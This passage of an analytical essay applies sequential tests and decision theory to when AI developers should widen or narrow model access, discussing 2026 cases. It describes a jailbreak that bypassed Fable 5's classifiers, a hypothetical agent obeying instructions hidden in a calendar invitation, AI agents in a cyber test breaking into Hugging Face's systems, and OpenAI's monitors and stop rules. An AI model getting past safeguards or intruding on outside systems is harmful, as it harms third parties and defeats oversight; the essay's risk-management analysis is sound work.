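A developer who wants protection against every rate above φ can use an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain it as the winnings of a gambler who bets against that hypothesis. The gambler starts with 1 and may change the bets as results come in, but must place each one before seeing the next result. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to end with more than 1, whatever the stopping rule. Ville's inequality then says that

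P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. The likelihood ratio for two single rates is an e-process, and the 1/k limit is a special case of Ville's inequality.

To widen access, the developer needs evidence against the hypothesis that the harm rate is above φ. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses an e-process of the same form to choose settings for AI models, testing the hypothesis that a setting's risk exceeds a tolerated level.

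Suppose φ is 0.001 and the gambler stakes half of their money on each test being clean. At fair odds for a harm rate of 0.001, a clean test increases the gambler's money by about 0.05% and a harm event halves it. This bet is equivalent to comparing a harm rate of 0.0005 with one of 0.001. The gambler reaches 32 times the starting money after 6,927 clean tests in a row.

A gambler who staked everything each time would reach the threshold in 3,465 tests, the same number as under the GLR, but would lose everything at the first event. The GLR gives the result of choosing the best stake after the tests, which is everything if no events occurred and less otherwise. It therefore needs fewer tests but has no guarantee.

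Someone unsure how much to stake can split the starting money among many gamblers, each betting on a different rate between 0 and 0.001. The sum of their winnings is still an e-process.

| Comparison at φ = 0.001 | Tests to reach 32 with no events | With one event | Chance of ever wrongly reaching 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLR | 3,465 | 6,305 | No guaranteed limit |
| Stake everything (0 against 0.001) | 3,465 | Never | At most 1/32 |
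| Stake half (0.0005 against 0.001) | 6,927 | 8,313 | At most 1/32 |
| Spread evenly over rates from 0 to 0.001 | about 5,100 | about 7,500 | At most 1/32 |
| Wald's test (0.0005 against 0.002) | 2,308 | 3,232 | At most 1/32, if the true rate is 0.002 or more |

On a clean run, spreading the money takes about 50% more tests than the GLR. The extra testing seems reasonable for a limit on error that holds for every rate above φ, however often the developer checks the results.

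A badly chosen bet can produce evidence that is valid but useless. Polson and colleagues simulated data with a true rate of 0.55 and compared rates of 0.80 and 0.50. The ratio drifted towards 0.50, although that rate was also false, and none of the 500 runs reached the threshold. The half-stake bet has a similar weakness. A system with a true rate of 0.0008 is tolerable at φ = 0.001, but the gambler's money tends to shrink because it grows steadily only when the true rate is below about 0.0007.

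Chugg and colleagues treat e-values mainly as evidence against a chosen hypothesis. A small e-value isn't evidence that the hypothesis is true, because cautious bets can produce one even when the hypothesis is false. To narrow access, the developer would need a second e-process against the hypothesis that the rate is at or below φ. If it compares 0.002 with 0.001, each harm event doubles it, and it reaches 32 after a result such as six events in no more than 698 tests. To act sooner, the developer would have to accept a lower threshold for narrowing.

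Unlike GLRs, e-values from separate testing teams can also be multiplied if the tests are independent, even if the second team began work only because the first team's results looked promising. Suppose two teams each run 3,000 clean tests with the half-stake bet. Each reports an e-value of about 4.5, and the product is about 20. If both teams tested the same scenarios, their results may be related, so the developer should instead average the e-values, which gives about 4.5.

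### Sequential tests of language models

Researchers have begun to use these methods on AI systems, mostly to evaluate or monitor them. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) built an audit from two e-processes that test opposing hypotheses. One is that the system has no failure mode, meaning a group of at least 5% of inputs on which performance falls below a set level. The other is that the auditor's search will eventually find a failure mode. The audit ends when either e-process reaches 20, which limits the chance of a wrong conclusion to 5%.

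One test of the method used a language model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked each of 81 notes for 28 categories of information, giving 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. With a required accuracy of 83%, an auditor that learned from each result concentrated its testing on the weak categories without being told which they were. In a separate simulation, an auditor that already knew where the failures were could prove the system faulty after as few as 15 to 25 cases.

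This speed is possible because the errors are common. An accuracy of 83% allows an error rate of 17%, which is not far from a cancer trial's target toxicity rate. Reaching a GLR of 20 takes 17 error-free tests at φ = 0.17 and 2,995 at φ = 0.001.

Certifying a system takes longer than finding a fault. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the auditor has a fixed budget for finding a failure, no valid test can have more than a 5% chance of passing the system before that budget runs out, because the next attempt might always find a failure. Their weaker auditors also passed systems that had failure modes. A red team can therefore justify narrowing access to an AI system quickly, but if it finds no problem, how reassuring that is depends on the team's skill.

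*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) comes closer to a ladder of access levels. The system samples five answers to each question, takes the majority answer and uses the level of agreement to measure confidence. It acts only when confidence is high enough. The method runs a separate e-process for each of 15 confidence cut-offs, to measure the evidence against the hypothesis that acting at that cut-off is unsafe. A lower cut-off lets the system act more often, much as a higher access level would.

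Other designs use the same threshold, one divided by the permitted error rate, for different decisions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises E-valuator, a 2025 method in which a separate model scores an AI system's work after each step. The monitor compares how likely those scores are for failed tasks and for successful ones, and raises an alarm if the ratio reaches the threshold. *CELEUS* (2026) aims to reduce the number of expensive judgements by selecting informative test cases and using predicted scores from a cheaper source to help estimate performance. Its error limit remains valid whenever testing stops.

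*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) presents a method for deciding when a language model has generated enough of an answer. The method restarts its e-process when conditions change and divides the permitted error among the segments, an approach that could also be used for AI releases. The first segment gets 6/π² of the total, about 61%, the second gets a quarter of the first's share, and the third gets a ninth of it, so the shares never add up to more than the total, however many restarts there are.

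An AI developer could restart in this way each time the model changes. With a total error of 5%, the thresholds for the first three versions would be about 33, 132 and 296. Reaching them with the half-stake bet at φ = 0.001 would take about 7,000, 9,800 and 11,400 clean tests, so a developer that updates its model every month might never finish testing.

### Rates too low to test

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing can't establish the reliability of life-critical software because it would take far too long. Suppose the target is one failure in a billion hours, which is common for critical aircraft systems. Reaching a GLR of 8 would take about 2.1 billion hours without a failure, or about 237 years for a thousand machines running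 continuously. Butler and Finelli also found that excessive testing would still be needed with reliability growth models, which use the pattern of past failures to predict how reliability improves as engineers fix faults.

Littlewood similarly found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest". For an AI system, a few thousand tests can support a claim about a harm rate of one in a thousand, but a claim about one in a million needs millions of tests or another kind of evidence.

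Prior evidence can help, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that evidence rather than on the tests. Suppose experts who have studied a system's design think there is a 90% chance that its harm rate is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is one in a thousand. A run of 2,079 clean tests is about 8 times as likely under the lower rate, so it should raise their confidence in that rate from 90% to 98.6%. But if the alternative is one in 100,000, which is still ten times the lower rate, the same tests should raise their confidence only from 90% to 90.2%.

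Breaking a harm into steps can save a lot of testing if the safeguards at each step fail independently. Suppose an attack has to get past two such safeguards, and each lets through one attack in a thousand. Both will fail together once in a million attacks, so a developer could test each safeguard 2,079 times instead of testing the whole system 2.1 million times. But an attack that gets past one safeguard may be more likely to get past the other, especially if both rely on similar AI models. To measure this, testers need attacks that have already passed the first safeguard, and those are rare if it works well. Butler and Finelli challenge the same assumption in fault-tolerant software, where engineers run separately written versions of a program and count on them to fail independently.

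A similar difficulty arises when a developer discounts evidence from an older version of an AI system, for example by counting 100,000 clean account-weeks with the previous model as 1,000 with the new one. The discount is a judgement about how similar the models are, and there may be too few tests of the new model to check that judgement.

Some engineers are less pessimistic about measuring reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Ashmore warns that engineers who merely follow a standard when they could have measured reliability may miss chances to reduce risk. For AI releases, this is a reason to measure the rates of common, moderate harms even where the worst harms are too rare to test.

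## How should the two thresholds be set?

A developer who has chosen a target rate φ still has to decide how much evidence to require before widening or narrowing access. Zhang leaves k1 and k2 to practical judgement, and warns that neither can be large in a trial with three to nine patients per dose. An AI developer with thousands of tests has more freedom, and can calculate k1 and k2 from how bad each kind of mistake would be. The calculation is standard decision theory, but applying it to AI access is new and untested.

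### From costs to cut-points

Start with an ordinary likelihood ratio for one safe rate over one unsafe rate at the current access level. Let G be the gain from widening access if the level is safe, and L the loss from widening it if the level is unsafe, both compared with holding. Once the results are in, widening is worthwhile if

P(safe) × G > P(unsafe) × L

The odds that the level is safe after the tests equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Rearranging gives the rule:

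Widen if the ratio exceeds (L ÷ G) × (prior odds that the level is unsafe)

Suppose that wrongly widening access to a browser agent would do $50 million of damage, and rightly widening it would bring $1 million of benefits. People who know the system put the odds that the current level is unsafe at 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance. The threshold is then 50 × 1/4 = 12.5. (The tests cover only the current level, so G has to allow for the chance that the next level up is unsafe even if this one is not.)

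Narrowing works the same way. Let B be the benefit of narrowing access if the level is unsafe, and C the loss from narrowing it if the level is safe.

Narrow if the ratio is below (B ÷ C) × (prior odds that the level is unsafe)

Zhang's rule narrows access at 1/k2, so k2 is one divided by this threshold. If B is twice C, prior odds of 1 to 4 give a threshold of 1/2 and a k2 of 2. The next table keeps B at twice C and changes only the prior odds.

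| Prior odds that the level is unsafe | k1 | k2 | Hold while the ratio is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 2 and 50 |
| 1 to 4 | 12.5 | 2 | 0.5 and 12.5 |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 and 5 |
| 1 to 50 | 1 | 25 | 0.04 and 1 |

The stakes determine the width of the holding range, whose top is always 25 times its bottom, and the prior odds move the whole range up or down. A developer who is confident enough before testing could therefore justify setting k1 to 1. Because the ratio is 1 before any tests, that would allow wider access with no testing.

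The GLR can only approximate this calculation, because the formula requires a Bayes factor when many rates are possible. Suppose φ is 0.001 and 2,500 tests produce no harm events, which gives a GLR of 12.2. The Bayes factor is also about 12.2 if safe rates are spread evenly from 0 to 0.001 and unsafe rates evenly from 0.001 to 0.002. It rises to about 100 if the unsafe rates extend to 0.01, and falls to about 5.4 if the unsafe rates still stop at 0.002 but the safe rates start at 0.0005. The same test results could therefore pass a threshold of 12.5 easily or fall well short of it, depending on which rates are considered plausible.

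The formula also assigns the same loss to a harm rate of 0.0011 as to one of 0.01, so 12.5 is better treated as a first guess, to be checked against the error rates it implies. Reaching a GLR of 12.5 takes 2,525 tests without an event, and a system exactly at the limit would achieve this 8% of the time.

### Where would the costs come from?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that could help estimate L and B. The first breaks a harm, such as a cyberattack, into a chain of events and combines expert estimates for each event into a range for the expected damage per year. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes linked by conditional probabilities, to estimate the chance that a threat passes a set limit. Both depend heavily on expert judgement, and most current models assume their inputs are independent, an assumption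 that Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical, highly uncertain settings and struggles with harms that nobody can quantify. A developer can avoid part of this problem by calculating how large the loss would have to be, relative to the gain, before widening stopped being worthwhile. With a GLR of 12.2 and prior odds of 1 to 4, widening is worthwhile if the loss is less than about 49 times the gain. People who can't agree on the exact ratio might still agree that it is well above or well below 49.

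Running it backwards doesn't help if the possible loss has no limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on structured arguments for the safety of AI systems, points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity of a harm appear infinite. If L is infinite, no amount of testing could justify wider access. B would be infinite too, so the developer would have to narrow access until nobody had any. Loss-based cut-points therefore make sense only for harms people are willing to give a finite weight.

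### Should widening need more evidence than narrowing?

Zhang sets k1 above k2 because dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) are serious, and in the simulated trials this reduced over-treatment, usually with little loss of accuracy. Safety regulation also favours caution. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a British principle under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

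The argument only partly applies to AI. In the table above, the harm from a mistaken widening is always 50 times the benefit of a correct one, but k1 exceeds k2 only if the odds that the level is unsafe are higher than 1 to 10. Strong earlier evidence of safety can make k2 larger than k1, even when the harm is serious.

Narrowing access is also more disruptive than moving down a dose. A phase 1 trial gives the lower dose to the next cohort, who never had the higher one, but an AI developer takes a tool away from people who already rely on it. Some of them may be using it to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that more capable models can strengthen cyberdefences as well as enable attacks. If access narrows, defenders who follow the rules lose the tool, while some attackers may switch to another model.

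The choice of k2 determines how often the developer narrows access needlessly. If φ is 0.001 and the developer decides after the first 100 tests at a new level, one harm event gives a GLR of 1/4.08 and two give about 1/61. The developer would therefore narrow access after one event if k2 is 2, but only after two if k2 is 8.

| True harm rate | Chance of narrowing with k2 = 2 | With k2 = 8 |
|---|---|---|
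| 0.0005 (half the target) | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 (ten times the target) | 63% | 26% |

A developer that updates its model often will face the 4.9% chance of a needless narrowing repeatedly. Over ten versions, each with a fresh count, the chance of at least one is about 39%. Customers who lose and regain access several times a year may stop trusting the system or look for ways around the restrictions. But a k2 of 8 would leave a system with ten times the tolerable harm rate in place about three times out of four.

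This choice is easier if the developer can narrow access less drastically. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group is to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The developer of a browser agent might disable purchases but still allow reading and searching. If this prevents as much harm with half the loss to users, the k2 of 2 derived above falls to 1, and the developer can act on weaker evidence.

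### Narrowing unless the tests favour safety

Every k2 that Zhang considers is above 1, so a trial moves down only if the data favour an intolerable rate. The arithmetic also works with a lower value. The following extension is not part of Zhang's design.

With k1 = 8 and k2 = 0.5, the developer widens access at a GLR of 8 or more, narrows it at 2 (1/k2) or less, and holds it in between. With no data the GLR is 1, so access narrows. At φ = 0.001, keeping a level open takes at least 693 clean tests, or 2,678 tests if one of them produces a harm event. A k2 below 1 therefore shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that a level is probably safe to keep it open.

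The cost formula gives a k2 below 1 when B ÷ C is greater than the prior odds that the level is safe. For example, if those odds are 4 to 1 and the benefit of narrowing rightly is eight times the loss from narrowing needlessly, k2 is 0.5. A k2 this low might suit a system that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify for one that sometimes sends an email too early.

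A k2 below 1 also changes the developer's incentives. If k2 is above 1, a developer who collects no data can keep access as it is indefinitely, and monitoring can only put that access at risk. With k2 = 0.5, the developer loses the level unless it produces evidence. But a new level has no record of use, so the rule would close it as soon as it opened. The developer would have to run the first 693 tests in a sandbox or a short trial exempt from the rule.

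OpenAI used a similar burden of proof in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model. It acted on that possibility without needing to show that the model had those capabilities.

A high k1 protects against a lucky run of tests but not against tests that miss half of all harm events, because a developer can reach any k1 by running more of the same tests. Halving φ to 0.0005 adds a safety margin that does protect against this, and it raises the number of clean tests needed for a GLR of 8 from 2,079 to 4,158. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin, to allow for problems such as tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do.

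### Four rounds of testing

The following hypothetical release uses φ = 0.001, k1 = 8 and k2 = 2. With prior odds of 1 to 4, these cut-points would suit a developer who thinks the harm from wrongly widening access is 32 times the benefit of rightly widening it, and the benefit of rightly narrowing access is twice the harm from needlessly narrowing it. Level A is a small pilot, and level B is open to all paying customers.

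| Round | Level | Harm events and total tests at that level | GLR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 in 1,000 | 2.72 | Hold |
| 2 | A | 0 in 2,500 | 12.2 | Widen to B |
| 3 | B | 1 in 100 | 1/4.08 | Narrow to A |
| 4 | A | Depends on which tests still count | – | – |

The developer holds after the first round because a system with twice the tolerable harm rate would still have a 14% chance of passing 1,000 tests without harm. Another 1,500 clean tests are enough to widen access. If the developer had used the k1 of 12.5 derived earlier, it would have held again because it would have needed 25 more clean tests.

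The single event at level B may be bad luck, since a system exactly at the limit has a 9.5% chance of at least one event in 100 tests. With k2 = 2, the developer still narrows access. The same event would also meet Zhang's alternative cut-off for closing level B permanently, so a developer who sets k2 near 2 should require much stronger evidence for permanent closure.

The developer then finds the cause. The agent had obeyed instructions hidden in a calendar invitation, and a new filter now blocks them. The 2,500 clean tests at level A were run without the filter, so the outcome of the fourth round depends on how much those tests still count.

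- If they all count, the GLR is still 12.2 and access widens again at once.
- If none count, the GLR is back at 1 and the developer needs 2,079 new clean tests.
- If each counts as half a test, the GLR is 3.49 and the developer needs 829 new clean tests.

The same question applies to the results at level B. If the developer keeps them all, the GLR would be only 1/2.25 even after another 100 clean tests at that level, so access would narrow again. Level B could stay open only after 33 more clean tests. If the developer deletes the event because the fault is fixed but keeps the 99 clean tests, the GLR rises from 1/4.08 to 1.10. Deleting only the event is hard to defend, because a change large enough to make it irrelevant may have made the clean results irrelevant too. Restarting the count at level B treats both kinds of result alike. The developer should also repeat the successful attack, and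 variations on it, before reopening the level.

In a related provision, OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when a significant change in how the company deploys a model makes an earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable", and the advisory group decides unclear cases. A developer using Zhang's rule could go further and list in advance which changes restart the count, such as a new model, a new tool or a new safeguard.

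### Who chooses the numbers, and when?

Recent work on thresholds for advanced AI deals mostly with φ, the amount of harm to tolerate, and less with k1 and k2, which determine how sure a developer must be. Even for φ, AI is well behind other industries. Ziosi and colleagues note that US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours. The regulator sets that limit, not the airlines or manufacturers.

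AI companies instead mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives figures for severity but not for probability. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, a catastrophic risk is one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

A company that doesn't state its thresholds as numbers is still judging how much risk to accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that capability tests can encode a tolerance for risk implicitly, much as the older trial designs have implied cut-points. A company that widens access after 400 clean tests has in effect chosen a k1 of about 1.5 for a target of one in a thousand, even if it never set k1 explicitly.

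Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. The case for regulators setting the cut-points is at least as strong, because users and bystanders bear much of L and C. A regulator might set φ, a minimum k1 and a maximum k2, and let developers choose stricter values.

Whoever chooses the numbers should do so before seeing any results. Suppose the developer has set k1 at 12.5 and the tests give a GLR of 12.2. If someone then re-estimates the loss at 48 times the gain instead of 50, k1 drops to 12 and access widens, and nobody could show that 48 is wrong. Revising the prior odds after a good round is worse, because it counts the same tests twice, once in the odds and once in the GLR.

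Koessler and colleagues make the same argument about risk thresholds in general, that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. They add that a fixed threshold creates an incentive to produce low estimates of risk instead. One of their remedies is to split an estimate into parts and give each part to different assessors. For k1, separate people could estimate the loss, the gain and the prior odds without knowing each other's answers.

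They also recommend that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them while risk estimates remain unreliable. That is sensible for φ, but a k1 that managers can ignore whenever it is inconvenient offers little protection. As a compromise, managers could depart from the rule freely to hold or narrow access, but would have to publish an explanation if they departed from it to widen access.

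Commercial pressure pushes both thresholds towards wider access. Before a release, expected revenue makes the gain from widening look larger, which lowers k1. Afterwards, paying customers make narrowing look more expensive, which raises k2. Bad publicity after an incident can have the opposite effect, but usually someone has already been harmed by then. Counting benefits to users and the public, but not the company's own revenue, would remove some of this bias.

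Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is partly justified because a model adds less risk if attackers can already use a similar one. But it also adds less benefit if legitimate users can already use that other model. If L and G both fall by 80%, their ratio is unchanged and so is k1. Ziosi and colleagues warn that measuring risk against a moving baseline can let the total rise unnoticed.

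Outsiders can't easily check how companies handle these pressures. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Some commitments had become weaker in later versions. Stelling and colleagues write that without a record of the reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change is a sensible revision or a retreat from the commitment.

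Some revisions are sensible, including some that tighten the rules. In 2026 OpenAI held back some large training runs while it set "higher bars" for the safety and security of their training environment, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company was also revising the framework itself. A developer can allow such changes by publishing each new cut-point with its reasons. A stricter cut-point could take effect immediately, while a looser one could apply only to tests that start after the announcement.

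## What evidence has led companies and governments to widen or narrow access?

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government repeatedly widened or narrowed access to powerful AI models. None of them published a target rate and cut-points first, but their decisions imply how much evidence they required. Narrowing required little, and a single finding was enough to close two models for weeks. It is harder to tell how much widening required, because the companies often published good results without saying how many tests they had run.

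### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

In April 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyberdefenders and companies that provide critical software. This restricted release resembles starting a trial at the lowest dose. Anthropic limited access because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, not because it had a record of harm. The company said it hoped to offer such models to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse.

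On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. In the public version, Claude Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers screen each exchange and pass most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The other version, Claude Mythos 5, does not have this restriction on cybersecurity work, and Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing members.

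The audience for this class of model therefore grew from a small group to the general public in one step. A dose-finding trial doesn't allow skipped dose levels, but Fable 5 with its safeguards is arguably a weaker dose than Mythos Preview. The public release depended on those safeguards, which the Glasswing members' version lacked, so the members' experience provided little evidence to support it.

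Most of the evidence for those safeguards came from people trying to break them. Anthropic paid outsiders to find flaws through a bug bounty, and reported that they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. A jailbreak is a way round a model's safeguards, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. An outside partner also found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

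If the 1,000 hours are treated as independent, finding no universal jailbreak gives a rough GLR of 8 for the hypothesis that testers find at most one per 480 hours of searching. That is moderate evidence, and the claim it supports is modest because a hundred attackers could put in 480 hours in an afternoon. The count also leaves out partial success. Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing, but that progress would not add to a count of complete jailbreaks.

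### One bypass and a suspension

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both new models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

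There is a reasonable case for acting on that report. Fable 5's safeguards were all that separated it from a model that Anthropic had considered too risky for general release, and somebody had got past them within days. Officials did not yet know how much else the method would unlock, and if it had unlocked the model's full abilities, waiting for more evidence could have been very harmful.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had not unlocked any special capability. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also said it had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. In its view, the bypass had unlocked some of the behaviour blocked by this margin, but not the dangerous behaviour the margin was there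 to protect against.

The two sides seem to have disagreed more about what counts as a harm event than about how strong the evidence was. Suppose every successful bypass counts, and the target is one success per million attempts. With k2 = 1.1, a single success in 600,000 attempts would justify narrowing access, so the government's decision was an ordinary move down. If a bypass counts only when it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, no harm event had occurred, and the report didn't justify narrowing access.

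Cancer trials face a similar choice, and their protocols often exclude side effects clearly caused by the disease and not the drug. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a similar test. It shows that the particular results in the report added little risk, but it can't by itself show that the same method would have failed on harder requests. Anthropic said the method had exposed none of the abilities unique to its Mythos models. It added that government researchers who had tested the old and new safeguards agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

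Anthropic also narrowed access further than the government had ordered. The directive covered foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the cyberdefenders using Mythos 5. A trial can always move down one dose because the lower dose exists before the trial starts, but an AI developer has to build a lower level of access in advance, which in this case required a way to verify users' nationality.

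Access was restored in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a vetted set of US organisations only. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It did not say how many attempts it tested. If the classifier had blocked all of 207 attempts, the GLR would be 8 in favour of a failure rate of at most 1%, so supporting this claim takes few attempts. If failures were independent, an attacker with 100 tries at a 1% failure rate would get through at least once about 63% of the time. Anthropic said that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

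More seriously, the figure covers only one known technique. Patching a known fault doesn't measure how many faults remain undiscovered, so it can't be the whole case for widening access. The rest of the case here was the finding that the original bypass had done little harm. The patch also made the model less useful, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

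### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded from the episode that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a new jailbreak. It and its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a scale for scoring each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even experts considerably |
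| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

A developer and a government could use this scale for jailbreaks as cancer trials use the five grades of side effect. They could agree beforehand that a jailbreak counts as a harm event only if it reaches a certain score. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain. If both sides had accepted such a scale before 9 June, they could still have disagreed about the score, but the point in dispute would have been clear.

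The draft doesn't yet specify a score at which access should narrow. Anthropic promises immediate countermeasures for the most severe class, and its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. The scores can also change over time, unlike the grade of a past side effect. Discoverability rises when someone posts the technique online, and capability gain falls when a rival releases a similar model. Investigators would have to rescore old jailbreaks before every decision, and a jailbreak could drop out of the count because the world had become more dangerous, even though the model was no safer.

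### Access to GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, and that the government would approve access customer by customer.

This approach widens access in very small steps and avoids having to withdraw a model from the public later. But approval depends on who the customer is, so access can widen without any new evidence about the model. Zhang's rule would apply only if someone pooled the results from the first customers and used them to decide on the next ones.

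OpenAI widened access after the limited preview. It later described the safeguards for that launch, including new classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity and better protection against universal jailbreaks found by automated attackers. It did not name a specific test result that had justified the wider release.

### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI's next decisions concerned a model called Astra, and many were about work inside the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. At High, OpenAI will not release a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At Critical, it must also reduce the risks sufficiently during development, because the model could cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

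| Date (2026) | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pause internal work on Astra that lacks stricter security | Could not rule out Critical cyber capability |
| August | Pause some training for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | A security incident, and the early results on Astra |
| 28 August | Restart the large run | New security requirements in place |
| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra | Stronger safeguards, and better test results than GPT-5.6 Sol |
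| 28 September | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Fell short of the company's safety bar |
| November | Release GPT-6.2 Astra | New safeguards, and mostly similar alignment results to GPT-6 Astra |

On 7 August, OpenAI had some test results and expert assessments suggesting that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it narrowed internal access without waiting for proof. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

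The security incident had involved other models. AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company stopped models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

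One incident led to a company-wide pause at OpenAI, which fits a very low tolerance for such events. The pause ended mostly because the environment changed. OpenAI restarted the large run after putting new security and safety requirements in place, including better isolation from the internet. Basing the restart on these changes is sensible if the cause of the incident is known, since repeating the old tests would reveal little about the new environment. But completing the improvements doesn't show how much risk remains, and OpenAI did not publish a failure rate for the new controls.

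### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI's clearest rule for narrowing access applies to alerts during training and testing. Automated monitors examine a model's actions and reasoning. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

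The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. That can be right even if most alerts are false. If only one alert in 200 is real, pausing by default is still worthwhile if an unstopped breach would do more than 199 times as much harm as a needless pause. A needless pause in a training run mainly wastes time and computing power, so the rule would be harder to justify for a public service. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

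Thirty minutes is also a long time for a fast AI agent. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors first detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass before staff pause the activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards in research, internal use and public release, some of which act faster. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, training now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Research systems can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

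An automatic stop after one detection is about as strict as a rule for narrowing access can be. Unlike Zhang's rule, it doesn't depend on how many hours the model had previously run without trouble. This is reasonable for a boundary that a model should never cross, because a long clean record doesn't make a breach in progress less dangerous.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

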